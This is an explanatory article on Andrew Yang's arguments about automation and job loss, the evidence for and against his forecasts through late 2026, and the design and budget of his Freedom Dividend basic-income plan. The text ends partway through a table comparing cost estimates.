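# Andrew Yang on automation, universal basic income and pausing advanced AI

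## Andrew Yang and the argument of "The War on Normal People"

Andrew Yang is an American entrepreneur and politician who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 on a promise to pay every adult $1,000 a month. He argues that machines and software are taking over the jobs most Americans do, and since 2023 he has also called for slowing the development of advanced AI. He trained as a lawyer and left corporate practice at 25 to start a company. It failed, as he recalls in his essay *What the Market Wants (or, The Worth of a Person)*, but a company he ran afterwards did well. In 2011 he founded Venture for America, a non-profit that gives new graduates two-year jobs at start-ups in American cities. Its work took him to Detroit, Cleveland, St. Louis and Baltimore, and he traces his worry about jobs to what he saw there.

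Yang filed to run for president in November 2017 and dropped out on February 11, 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *Andrew Yang presidential campaign, 2020*. He had never held elected office, but he appeared in seven debates. In 2021 he left the Democrats and founded the Forward Party, which he co-chairs and presents as a way out of two-party conflict.

Automation is the use of machines or software, including AI, to do tasks that people were paid to do. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every adult, with no income test or work requirement. Yang calls his version the Freedom Dividend. He made the case for it in *The War on Normal People*, published in April 2018, though most of the book is about why he thinks the country will need it.

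### Who the normal people are

Yang uses "normal" in the statistical sense. *The War on Normal People*, Eliason's page of extracts from the book of the same name, gives Yang's figures. The median American has no college degree, earned $31,099 in 2016, and has a net worth of about $36,000, all but $6,000 of it in a house and a car. This person could not cover a surprise $500 bill from savings. The portrait is a composite, since few people are at the median on every measure. Yang uses it to correct the reader's sense of what is normal, because the reader is probably a graduate with graduate friends. Slightly under a third of Americans have degrees, so the chance that five people picked at random all have one is about one in 280.

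The "war" in the title is a metaphor for an incentive. Yang says there is "no malice in it", because clever people earn their living by finding cheaper ways to do the work most people do.

### The chain of argument

Put as a series of claims, the book's case is roughly this:

1. About half of American workers are in five groups of jobs: clerical work, retail, food service, driving and manufacturing.
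2. Much of this work is routine, and software and robots can do more of it each year.
3. Firms save money by automating, and a firm that holds back loses to one that doesn't.
4. The new jobs are fewer, in other places and for people with other skills, and retraining rarely closes the gap.
5. Where jobs disappear, many people leave the workforce for good, and families and towns come apart.
6. What happened to factory towns after 2000 will therefore happen to much of the country, and it may end in violence.

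Yang's job counts, retraining results and disability figures are evidence about the past, while his claims about the pace of automation and unrest are forecasts. He links them by analogy, treating the loss of about five million factory jobs between 2000 and 2015 as a small-scale trial of what comes next. He attributes 80 percent of that loss to automation, a share that economists dispute.

The arithmetic supports the claim about half the workforce. The Washington Free Beacon's *Andrew Yang and the Normies*, a hostile review, reports the book's head counts, which total 68 million: 22 million people in office and administrative support, 14.5 million in retail, 12.9 million in food preparation, 9.7 million in trucking and 9.1 million in production. The trucking figure must include other transport work, since Yang counts 3.5 million truck drivers. In a chapter of the book posted on his campaign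 website, Yang cites a Federal Reserve count of 62 million routine jobs, or 44 percent of the total. That implies about 141 million jobs, so the five groups make up 48 percent.

In the same chapter, Yang thinks a job's exposure to automation depends on whether the work is routine, rather than whether it is blue-collar or white-collar (office work that consists mainly of handling information). He remembers drafting contracts as a young lawyer by finding the most similar earlier deal and replacing its terms, and he calls such work "intellectual manual labor". A doctor or an accountant trains for years and then repeats small variations on the same task, which leaves records a machine can learn from.

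Yang's evidence for this is uneven. Some of it is simple headcounts. Goldman Sachs had 600 traders at the New York Stock Exchange in 2000 and two in 2017, supported by 200 computer engineers. Some comes from interested parties, such as the legal-processing executive who told him that software reviewed documents with 85 percent accuracy, against 60 percent for lawyers. Some is prediction, including a forecast that insurance would lose a quarter of its staff by 2025. Yang concedes that licensing laws will slow automation in medicine, and he quotes a neuroscientist's view that most AI systems of the time beat any human at one task but were "dumber than a two-year old" at everything else.

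Yang's argument is strongest on incentives, because it requires no bad intentions and little foresight. Trucking is his standard example. Morgan Stanley estimated that self-driving freight would save $168 billion a year: $70 billion in labor, $35 billion in fuel, $36 billion from fewer accidents and $27 billion from better use of the trucks. Paying 3.5 million drivers their $40,000 a year to stay at home would cost $140 billion, so the industry could do that and still save money. The estimated saving explains why so many engineers were working on self-driving trucks. Quillette's *The War on Normal People* (2018), a sympathetic review, summarizes the book's point that once one competitor automates, the others have to follow.

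Yang agrees with the usual objection that technology has always created jobs as well as destroying them. In WhoWhatWhy's *A Universal Basic Income Will Save the Country*, a 2018 radio interview, he called the statement "100% true" and then described a hundred truck drivers being replaced by five or ten logistics managers with degrees, in Seattle. In the book, he asks whether millions of new jobs will appear for middle-aged people with little schooling, near where they live now. That is a much harder test than the one economists usually apply, and a fairer one if the question is what happens to the people who lose their jobs, since a rise in total employment would not show that they had found work. He adds that Americans have become less likely to move, with 1.6 percent changing state in 2015, compared with 3.5 percent in 1970.

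Yang most wants to rule out retraining as a remedy, since it was what other politicians offered. He consistently says that it mostly fails, but his figures vary. In the Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he cited one set of results showing almost no difference between retrained workers and others, and another study showing a success rate of about 37 percent. He gave The Globe Post a range of zero to 15 percent. In the book, he writes more carefully that programs "as currently practiced" show few benefits, if any.

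In a 2012 Labor Department survey that the book cites, 41 percent of those who had lost manufacturing jobs between 2009 and 2011 were still unemployed or had stopped looking for work. Many applied for disability benefits. In Michigan, about half of the 310,000 people who left the workforce between 2003 and 2013 went on disability. Nationally, fewer than 1 percent of recipients leave the rolls in a year, partly because anyone who shows they can work loses the payment. Yang conflated these figures when he told WhoWhatWhy that 40 percent of the Michigan workers who lost factory jobs ended up on disability. If half of those who give up work go on disability, and at most 41 percent give up, the share is closer to a fifth.

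Yang then argues that men without steady work look like poor prospects to women, so fewer couples marry and more mothers raise children alone. Among men aged 21 to 30 without a bachelor's degree, 22 percent had not worked at all in the previous year, up from 9.5 percent in 2000. Drug overdoses killed about 59,000 Americans in 2016. Yang sums up the pattern in a line that reviewers often quoted, "In places where jobs disappear, society falls apart". The figures show job loss and social damage occurring together, but not how much of the damage came from job loss and how much from other causes, such as the supply of opioids. The book also describes that supply, reporting that in 12 states doctors wrote more opioid prescriptions than there were people.

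The last step in Yang's argument is the most speculative. He borrows the scholar Peter Turchin's theory that revolutions follow when a country has too many rivals for elite positions, falling living standards and a state short of money, and he thinks the United States is close to having all three. He then imagines truckers, many of whom own their vehicles, blocking the highways. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the revolt in the book leads to riots, a white nationalist party and the secession of California, an outcome Yang calls "depressingly plausible". He predicted the trucker riots for 2024, and they did not happen. The rest of his case does not depend on this scenario, since someone could reject all of it and still accept that displaced workers fare badly and that more workers will be displaced.

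### What the market pays for

Yang's economic case rests on a moral argument that wages were already a bad measure of what people contribute. He has repeated this argument more often than any of the statistics. Employers pay for what is scarce and profitable, so they pay corporate lawyers and financiers well, and coaches and artists poorly. Nobody pays a parent for raising a child at home. "Right now the market says, 'Being a mother, zero,'" he told the Carnegie Council.

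Automation widens the gap by ending the scarcity of ordinary labor. Call centers once had to hire people to answer their phones, which gave even unskilled labor a price. When software does the job for less, that price falls. Yang writes that AI will replace conscientious and lazy call center workers alike. In the book he adds "Unskilled Labor and Normal People" to a list of things the market undervalues, next to caregiving, journalism and the environment. He thinks the urge to turn coal miners into programmers comes from the same mistake. People have confused human value with economic value, he told The Globe Post, so they assume that anyone who loses their economic value must be retrained until they regain it.

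Even so, Yang did not want to stop the technology in 2018. He said in MIT Technology Review's *Universal income vs. the robots* (2018) that automated trucks could save many of the 4,000 or so lives lost each year in truck accidents. In *A New Kind of Economy*, he described to Clarke (2018) two views of what jobs are for. If the purpose of a job is to get a task done, a restaurant that can serve its food with fewer people should do so. If the purpose is to give people structure and keep order, the government might make restaurants employ staff they don't need. Yang takes the first view, so he has to find people another source of income and structure. He proposes cash to provide the income and has two further proposals for the structure.

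### Remedies other than cash

"Human-centered capitalism" is Yang's name for a market economy that the government steers toward well-being. Yang2020's *Human-Centered Capitalism*, a campaign page, lists three tenets: people matter more than money, the unit of the economy is each person and not each dollar, and markets exist to serve common goals. In practice, Yang would mainly change what the government measures. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces, can rise while most people gain nothing. Yang points out that Simon Kuznets, the economist who presented the measure to Congress in 1934, warned against using it to judge a nation's welfare. Yang wants the government to publish 28 measures, including median income, healthy life expectancy, childhood success rates and deaths from despair.

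Yang says these measures would be straightforward to set up. That is true of infant mortality, which governments already count, but "national optimism" and "artistic and cultural vibrancy" would be harder to measure. He also gives no rule for what officials should do when one measure rises and another falls. The proposal is stronger when he applies it to people with power. He would pay regulators salaries that compete with private industry and then bar them from ever working in it, so that they don't go easy on a future employer.

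The book's other proposal is a second currency, "digital social credits". It builds on time banking, in which neighbors earn credit by doing things for each other, such as giving a lift to the doctor, and spend it on help for themselves. Yang gave Clarke an example of the government version. Federal officials pick a region and a problem, such as school results in Mississippi. Someone tutors children and records the hours, a local non-profit confirms them, and the tutor receives credits to trade, spend on discounts and experiences, or exchange for dollars. Yang2020's *Modern Time Banking* describes a more modest scheme, in which an app tracks the points, local administrators decide what earns them, and the prizes include ball-game tickets and a visit to the White House.

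Yang would give the tutor credits instead of money for a psychological reason. An offer of $2 for a small task is easy to ignore, he writes, while 200 points are "strangely compelling", and people already work hard for status on review sites. He also expects the government to get billions of dollars' worth of useful activity while spending much less. This works only if most people never cash in their credits, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that displaced workers would come to rely on them. His evidence is loyalty cards and online badges, which show that points can change small habits but not that they could give a former trucker a sense of purpose.

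### Two criticisms

In *The War on Normal People* (2018), Publishers Weekly's reviewer wrote that the book describes the crisis far better than it solves it. The reviewer thought that a basic income had little chance in such a polarized country, and that utopian proposals weakened a warning worth hearing. The political theorist Karl Widerquist, an ally who has written about basic income since the 1990s, partly agreed. He worried that readers would remember the problems better than the remedies, although in his *The War on Normal People* (2019) he called the remedies "serious and realistic".

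Yang argues that the conventional alternatives are unrealistic. He told MIT Technology Review that it is "much more feasible to modify our capital flows" than to overhaul the schools or train millions of people for jobs that may not suit them. This is convincing as a point about administration, since a government that can mail checks may still be bad at teaching programming. But the reviewer doubted that the idea could win enough votes. On that question, Yang can point to Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue since 1982, and to the guaranteed-income bill that passed the House of Representatives in 1971 before failing in the Senate. These precedents show that the idea is not politically unthinkable, but they fall far short of showing that Congress would pass it now.

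The Washington Free Beacon's reviewer made a more personal charge, concluding that Yang is afraid of normal people, that the basic income is a payment to keep them from revolting, and that social credits would open the way to the state supervising how citizens live. The trucker scenario and some of Yang's remarks invite this reading. He told Clarke that jobless men spend 75 percent of their time on video games and online pornography. The book's figures are far milder. Of the hours they no longer worked, young men without degrees had spent 75 percent at the computer, mostly playing games, and the unemployed among them averaged 8.6 hours of games a week.

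The charge of paternalism is weak against the cash payment, however, because Yang's plan has no caseworker and lets people spend the money as they like. He also attacks the rich for habitually treating the poor as "weak-willed children", and quotes the writer Rutger Bregman's line that poverty is a lack of cash, not character. The charge is stronger against the credits. They are voluntary, and in the campaign's version each community chooses what to reward, but in the book Yang suggests giving them to people who stay physically fit. That would have the government grading how citizens live, as the reviewer feared.

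## Is automation destroying jobs as Yang predicts?

Yang makes three testable claims about automation. He says it eliminated about four million factory jobs after 2000. In 2018 and 2019 he warned that it would soon threaten some three million truck drivers, and in February 2026 he predicted that it would eliminate millions of office jobs within 18 months. Much of the research contradicts his claim about factory jobs, and the mass loss of trucking jobs has not happened. The period for his office forecast ends in August 2027.

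### Factory jobs

Yang says Donald Trump won in 2016 because automation had removed four million manufacturing jobs, many of them in swing states. In *Issues 2020*, a critical brief for the Manhattan Institute, Cass (2019) quotes him naming Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Missouri and adding that "those communities have never recovered". The four million figure matches the figures in Yang's book.

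Yang's campaign based the claim on a 2017 study by economists at Ball State University. They attributed nearly 88 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to rising productivity and about 13 percent to trade, according to NPR's *FACT CHECK* (2019).

The dispute became public at the Democratic debate in Ohio on October 15, 2019. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had earlier called automation "a good story", said the main reason for job losses was "bad trade policy". Yang responded by citing the self-service kiosks in every McDonald's and the 3.5 million truckers whose work his friends were learning to automate. Greenberg (2019), in *What's the manufacturing job killer, automation or trade?*, noted that the two were partly discussing different jobs, since Warren meant factories and Yang mostly meant shops and trucks. The Associated Press sided with Yang in a fact check, writing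 that economists mostly blame automation. The economist Melissa Kearney, who had studied the question, told The Hill, "That fact check strikes me as incorrect" (Maryland Population Research Center, *Melissa Kearney and Katharine Abraham's paper featured in The Hill*).

Much of the disagreement comes from how economists measure productivity. The Ball State economists in effect asked how many workers the factories of 2010 would have needed if each had produced only as much as a worker did in 2000. They counted the difference as jobs lost to productivity. The labor economist Susan Houseman objects to this kind of reasoning in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018). She starts from an identity that holds by definition:

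growth in factory jobs, relative to the whole private sector = relative growth in factory output − relative growth in output per factory worker

If manufacturing output grows as fast as output in the rest of the economy, productivity accounts for all of the relative decline in manufacturing jobs. The published statistics appear to fit this pattern. From 1979 to 2000, inflation-adjusted manufacturing output grew at 97 percent of the private-sector rate.

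Houseman shows that one industry produces this result. Computers and electronics make up only about 13 percent of manufacturing by value added, but government statisticians adjust their prices for quality. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 computers one year and 1,000 computers twice as good the next. The statistics may then show output and productivity doubling, even though the factory has installed no new machines and laid nobody off. The Ball State method would count 100 jobs lost to productivity, because the new output would have taken 200 workers at the old rate. Houseman found that for the real computer industry, the study counted five times as many jobs "not filled due to productivity" as the industry had lost, a result she called "absurd".

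Excluding the computer industry, manufacturing output grew at only 45 percent of the private-sector rate from 1979 to 2000, and at 12 percent in the 2000s. Most of American manufacturing therefore lost ground because it was producing little more than before, as one would expect if imports were taking its customers. Houseman adds that higher productivity need not reduce employment, because it lowers prices, and if customers then buy enough extra goods, the factory needs as many workers as before.

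Michael Hicks, a co-author of the Ball State study, conceded part of this to NPR, writing that productivity is not the same as automation because it also rises when workers are better educated or managers organize the work better. He still thought it mattered more than trade. But Yang had been quoting the study's 88 percent figure as the share of job losses caused by automation, which the study did not measure.

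The timing of the job losses also fits trade better than automation. Manufacturing employment was fairly stable through the 1990s, then fell by 3.4 million, or 20 percent, between 2000 and 2007. CEPR's *Making Andrew Yang Smarter* (2019) points out that China joined the World Trade Organization during those years and the US trade deficit grew from 3 percent of GDP to almost 6 percent. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places more and less exposed to Chinese imports. Autor and his co-authors attribute up to 40 percent of the job losses between 2000 and 2007, or about 1.4 million jobs, to competition from China. Katharine Abraham and Kearney estimated that industrial robots had eliminated about 1.1 million jobs since 1999, and trade with China about twice as many.

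Comparisons between industries support the same conclusion. At an event described in the Upjohn Institute's *Understanding the Decline in Manufacturing Employment*, Houseman said that industries competing directly with Chinese imports lost many jobs, while in those with easily automated tasks, the type of job changed but the number held up. Germany and South Korea use more robots per head than the United States and have kept a larger share of their workers in factories.

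These estimates don't establish exactly what share of the job losses automation caused. Robots are only one form of automation, and Autor attributes at most 40 percent of the losses to China, so the rest must have other causes. Some of the trade effect also depends on technology, because a company needs software and fast communications to run a supply chain across the Pacific. Teresa Fort, an economist at Dartmouth, told Greenberg that researchers cannot fully separate the effects of trade and technology. Still, the estimate of 1.1 million jobs lost to robots is far below Yang's figure of four million lost to automation.

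The claim about the election is weaker still. A critic of the China research argues in an essay for AEI, a free-market think tank, that import competition eliminated too few jobs to have caused a populist backlash by itself. If so, the smaller effect of robots could hardly have caused one by itself either.

The correction matters for Yang's forecast because he treats the factory towns as a preview of what automation will do. They do show how badly people and places fare when many jobs disappear at once. But manufacturers had been automating for decades without a collapse like the one after 2000, so imports probably explain why the jobs disappeared so quickly. Yang needs separate evidence that automation can eliminate jobs that fast. Autor told NPR that nothing like China's entry into world trade will happen again, but that in the long run automation may matter as much as trade or more.

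### Truck drivers

During his campaign, Yang called truck driving the most common job in 29 states and warned that at least three million drivers could lose their jobs, according to Axios' *Andrew Yang promises to protect American trucking industry from automation*. He told The New York Times that self-driving vehicles alone would be "enough to create riots in the street".

About three million people drive trucks for a living, but self-driving trucks threaten far fewer of them in the near term. In *Driverless?* (2018), the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that about 294,000 were at risk, nearly all of them long-distance drivers. Highway driving is the easiest part of the job to automate, while local drivers deal with city traffic, awkward loading docks and customers. The accounting firm PwC was more pessimistic, and in 2018 it rated at least 40 percent of transport and storage jobs at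 high risk in the long run. Greenberg reports that PwC placed self-driving trucks in a third wave of automation, which was then about ten years away, because they have to make decisions in real time in real-world conditions.

Driverless freight has since become a commercial business, but a small one. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began commercial runs without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. One route has little effect on the national workforce. The financial incentive Yang described already existed in 2018, but the technology was not ready.

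Yang may turn out to have been right but early. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey study, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect most of the decline in American jobs over the next decade to come in office support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics. In 2018, Yang listed all three as exposed to automation.

Yang now says he was wrong about which jobs automation would threaten first. In South Park Commons' *Is AI about to Tear Society Apart?*, he argues that coders are more at risk than truck drivers, and that he should have warned management consultants and law graduates as well. This corrects his campaign message more than his book. He spent two years campaigning mostly about truckers and call centers, and so warned many of the wrong people, but his book had already described a young lawyer's work as routine.

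### "The End of the Office"

In his latest forecast, a February 2026 blog post titled *The End of the Office*, Yang wrote that AI would "kick millions of white-collar workers to the curb" in the next 12 to 18 months, a deadline that falls between February and August 2027. He also expected the number of white-collar workers in the United States, which he put at about 70 million, to fall by 20 to 50 percent "in the next several years", but gave no specific date. That would be a loss of 14 million to 35 million jobs.

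As in his book, he expects competition to spread the cuts, but now investors enforce it:

1. AI learns to do work that consists of processing information and presenting it to someone who decides.
2. One company cuts staff, and its costs fall.
3. Investors bid up its shares and sell those of rivals that have kept their people.
4. The rivals cut too, whether or not they wanted to.

Yang thinks middle managers are the most vulnerable because they have become expensive. He also expects the damage to reach people who never touch a computer at work, such as dry cleaners, who would have fewer business shirts to launder. He expects the pressure on jobs to continue, telling CNBC in June 2026 that companies were on course to spend about $1 trillion on AI and could recover it only by saving on labor, or "headcount" (Richmond, 2026, *AI CEO On CNBC*).

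The argument depends most on step 2. Cutting staff raises profits only if the software and the remaining people can do the work, and investors will not reward a company for long if its service gets worse. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a survey in which more than 90 percent of executives said that AI had not affected employment, and almost as many said it had not affected productivity. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects work to shift toward checking and supervising what AI produces. The writer Richard Hanania doubts that managers are as ruthless as the theory requires. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts his list of reasons why managers keep people they don't need, the first of which is having someone to boss around.

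Yang has also cited a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. "And I believe him," Yang said, according to The American Bazaar. Amodei made that prediction in May 2025 and said it could happen within one to five years. By May 2026 he was also describing a less severe possibility, in which AI does 90 percent of a job and everyone works on the remaining 10 percent.

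Other forecasters put the losses near the bottom of Yang's range. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes an Anthropic scenario in which a fifth of these jobs disappear within four years, which would be 14 million by Yang's count. Anthropic presented it as one of three levels of disruption, not as a prediction. *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the bank expects AI to displace just over 9 percent of American workers, or about 15 million people. That estimate covers every occupation, and displaced workers may find other jobs. Ramírez and colleagues think that 6 million to 16 million workers may have to change occupation by 2035, though the economy could create more jobs than it loses. They also estimate that only about one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, which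 supports Yang's worry about what happens to workers after they lose their jobs.

### The labor market in late 2026

Ten months after the post, most of the headline figures do not suggest a wave of firings. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America. Employers laid off about 1 percent of their workers in September, and new claims for unemployment benefits were averaging 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest since the series began.

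These figures are better for testing a forecast of mass layoffs than a forecast that people will slowly be shut out of work. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it counts a graduate who waits tables as employed. Benefit claims leave out most new graduates because they have no job to lose. The hiring data look much worse than the layoff data. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Lichtenberg reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

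Goldman's economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. American employers lay off about 1.6 million people in a normal month, so the total for three and a half years equals about four days of ordinary layoffs. The monthly number was not rising steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 that employers blamed on AI, but only 1,265 in October.

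The count includes only layoffs that a company announced and attributed to AI, so it omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also be too high, because a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. As of June 2026, Goldman separately estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month. At that pace, losing 14 million jobs would take more than a century. Yang expects the pace to rise sharply, as it would have to for his prediction to come true.

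The best evidence for Yang's prediction comes from jobs that employers never filled. The Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers as writing that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

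The researchers define white-collar work much more narrowly than Yang does. They count about 32 million such jobs, less than half his 70 million, so the gap is between 4 and 5 percent of the jobs they expected. The gap's size also depends on the trend they chose, and they caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

Young workers in exposed occupations seem to have suffered most. Researchers at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found in August 2026 that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent below the level they expected, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Some of these workers will have taken jobs in other fields, so the gap does not mean that 19 percent are out of work. It also depends on how well the researchers estimated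 what would have happened without AI. But it fits the Burning Glass finding that the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent lower than usual in industries that use AI widely and barely changed elsewhere.

Older workers are less likely to miss out on a first job, but those who lose a job to AI have more trouble replacing it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is closer to the mid-career hardship Yang described, though on a much smaller scale so far.

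Yang's 18-month forecast could still come true, but a fair test should count only losses caused by AI, because millions of Americans lose their jobs in any 18 months. If "millions" means at least two million and the measure is the net fall in white-collar jobs, those jobs would have to disappear about seven times as fast as they have since April 2023. Goldman's economists expect a larger effect, but after 2027. Companies have tended to automate during recessions, when they are cutting staff anyway, and the bank does not forecast a recession next year. If Goldman is right, Yang's forecast will miss its deadline, though he may still be right that AI will reduce white-collar employment.

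### What executives tell Yang

Yang also relies on what business leaders tell him. In *The End of the Office* he quotes the unnamed head of a publicly traded technology company who was firing 15 percent of his workers and would "probably" cut another 20 percent in two years and 20 percent more two years after that. If each cut applies to the remaining staff, the company would lose 46 percent of its workforce in four years.

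He went further on the British podcast *Triggernometry* on November 28, 2026, where he also called for the United States and China to slow AI development. He said chief executives privately plan to cut half their staff. According to International Business Times' *Former Democratic Presidential Candidate Makes Bombshell Claims About Dangers Of AI* (2026), he repeated that AI would "wipe out millions of white-collar jobs" and added that it would "decimate" creative work. But he conceded that some companies blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons.

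The private remarks are weak evidence. Nobody can check whether the unnamed executives carried out their plans, or how many others told Yang something different. Executives who seek out a well-known critic of automation to talk about layoffs are probably not typical. They may also exaggerate to sound ahead of the competition, and the concession about false excuses is a reason to doubt what executives say about AI in private as well as in public.

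Surveys offer a broader view and support a milder version of the claim. *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026), in International Business Times UK, reports that 99 percent of chief executives polled by the consulting firm Mercer expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. That figure counts any expected reduction, whether 2 percent of staff or half. The poll also measured expectations rather than results, and most of the executives in Tangermann's report had no results to describe when asked.

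Yang has better evidence from his own company. He runs Noble Mobile, a phone carrier that gives customers money back, and he told CNBC that it was replacing junior hires with AI. "The easiest people to fire are the people you haven't hired yet," he said. Asked about junior analysts and engineers, he answered "100%". He has a commercial interest in the subject. He pitches low-cost services like his as a business opportunity in an economy where AI holds down wages, and *The End of the Office* ends by offering three free months of Noble Mobile. Still, he was describing his own company's hiring decision on the record. His example also shows why the official figures are hard to interpret, because layoff counts don't include a junior engineer whom Noble Mobile never hired.

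## The Freedom Dividend: design, cost and evidence from cash trials

Yang's Freedom Dividend would pay each adult citizen $1,000 a month, and nobody would have to show why they needed it. This would include a junior engineer who can't get hired and has no way to prove that AI is the reason.

The plan's age limits changed over time. In the 2018 book, people qualified from 18 to 64. Inverse's *This Presidential Hopeful Wants to Save America From an A.I. Takeover* describes an early campaign version in which those without a high-school diploma had to wait until they were 20. The campaign later dropped the upper limit, and every citizen over 18 qualifies in the version on its page *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* (Yang 2020). Including retirees added about 50 million people and roughly $600 billion a year.

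### What people would keep and what they would give up

Recipients would keep Social Security pensions, disability insurance, unemployment insurance, veterans' disability pay, Medicare and housing assistance. They would have to choose between the dividend and what Yang calls "cash and cash like benefits": food stamps (SNAP), cash welfare (TANF), the nutrition program for mothers and infants (WIC), help with heating bills, and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which goes to poor people who are old or disabled. Anyone who got more from those programs than from the dividend could stay on them. Yang thought few would, since most people on them get $500 or $600 a month and fear losing it over a missed form.

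The choice saves money, and its defenders say it also rewards work. In *There is No Policy Proposal by Any 2020 Presidential Candidate More Progressive*, the basic-income advocate Santens imagines a man named Tom who gets $750 a month in benefits and is offered a job paying $2,000. Taking the job would end his benefits, so he would gain only $1,250. With the $1,000 dividend in place of the benefits, he would gain the full $2,000. If he could collect both, he would go from $1,750 without the job to $3,000 with it, a gain of $1,250 again. Santens concludes that adding the dividend to welfare would preserve the existing penalty on work. But it would also give Tom $750 a month more than the dividend alone while he has no job, and Yang set out to help people without jobs.

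Critics on the left objected that the poorest would gain least. "It's basically saying the grant will be bigger for higher income folks," the economist J.W. Mason said in *The "Freedom Dividend"*, a CBS News report (Mitchell 2019). In the same report, Matt Bruenig, who runs a left-wing think tank, called the rule inconsistent. He could not tell whether people would keep the earned income tax credit, which is also a cash benefit because it can pay a low-wage worker thousands of dollars more than the worker owes in tax.

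### Why cash, and why a "dividend"

Yang's main reason for unconditional cash is that people know their own needs, which change from month to month. In WNYC's *'A Game Changer'*, he said this "agency and autonomy" is far more valuable than steering money toward particular expenses. His second reason is that governments are bad at targeting. In *Radical Proposal*, Miller reports that Yang cited pandemic aid for renters as an example in 2021. Eight months after Congress authorized $46.5 billion, 89 percent of it had not reached anyone. Santens adds that about two in five people who qualify for food stamps never apply.

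The word "dividend" presents the payment as an owner's share of national wealth, and Yang has said that the name tested well with conservatives. He often compared it to Alaska's yearly payment and called technology "the oil of the 21st century". The comparison is politically effective, but it is economically loose because the two payments are funded differently. Alaska invests oil revenue and pays residents out of the returns, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Yang had no such fund and would have paid people six to twelve times as much, mostly from consumption taxes that recipients would also pay.

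### The budget

Yang planned to fund the dividend mainly with a value-added tax (VAT) of 10 percent, about half the usual European rate. Suppose a sawmill sells a furniture maker $100 of lumber and adds $10 in tax, which it sends to the government. The furniture maker sells a table for $300, charges the buyer $30 in tax, subtracts the $10 it paid the sawmill and sends the government $20. The government gets $30 in all, a tenth of the table's price before tax. *Value-Added Tax* (Yang 2020) argues that a company like Amazon can move its profits abroad but still has to sell to Americans, and that a VAT will keep raising money when software does jobs that used to generate income tax.

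He also claimed there that this tax could pay for the dividend, but it could not do so alone. In *Andrew Yang’s universal basic income proposal, explained*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Jacobson (2019) counts roughly 210 million adults, so giving each $12,000 a year would cost $2.52 trillion annually. Yang expected about $800 billion from the VAT and at least $500 billion from having people choose between benefits and cash, which leaves $1.22 trillion. He counted on economic growth to bring in another $800 billion to $900 billion in taxes, and on healthier, more secure people to save $100 billion to $200 billion on emergency rooms, jails and homeless shelters. The remaining $120 billion to $320 billion would come from taxes on high earners, financial trades and carbon, so the plan roughly balances on his own figures.

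Yang's plan balances only because it counts on economic growth. He took his growth figure from *Modeling the Macroeconomic Effects of a Universal Basic Income* (Nikiforos, Steinbaum and Zezza, 2017), a study for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute. The model assumes that the economy has idle capacity, so businesses produce and hire more when households spend more. It also assumes that cash doesn't make people work less and that higher taxes don't change how households behave. In the model, if the government borrows the money to pay $1,000 a month, GDP is 12.56 percent larger after eight years. If it taxes households instead, their total income doesn't change and the basic model shows no growth. Growth is 2.62 percent in a version where poorer households spend more of each extra dollar than richer ones, according to Morris (2017) in *Universal Basic Income Could Grow the U.S. Economy by an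 Extra 12.5%*.

Yang's revenue estimate used the study's result for payments funded by borrowing, although he said his plan would not need borrowing. Scaled down to 2.62 percent growth, his $800 billion to $900 billion becomes $170 billion to $190 billion. His original estimate also assumed that Washington would collect 32 to 36 cents of each extra dollar of output, when it collected about 16 cents of each dollar in 2019. The institute objected in *When and How Unconditional Cash Can Grow the Economy* (Abernathy and Wong 2019) that it had tested payments added to existing benefits and funded by debt or progressive taxes, not Yang's plan. Models also differ on whether a basic income would grow or shrink the economy. For a $6,000 yearly payment, the Roosevelt model projects growth of up to 6.8 percent, while Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Options for Universal Basic Income* projects more federal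 debt and a smaller economy.

The best-known independent estimate of Yang's budget came from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes. Pomerleau's *Does Andrew Yang’s “Freedom Dividend” Proposal Add Up?* used a count of 236 million adult citizens and found that his plan would cover a little less than half of the dividend's cost.

| Billions of dollars a year | Yang's campaign | Pomerleau |
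|---|---|---|
| Cost of the payments | 2,520 (at 210 million adults) | 2,800 |
| 10 percent VAT | 800 | 952 |
| Savings from the choice between benefits and cash | 500 to 600 | 151 |
| Savings on health care, jails and shelters | 100 to 200 | none counted |
| Tax revenue from growth | 800 to 900 | −124 |
| Other taxes | the remainder | 338 |
| Shortfall | none | 1,482 |

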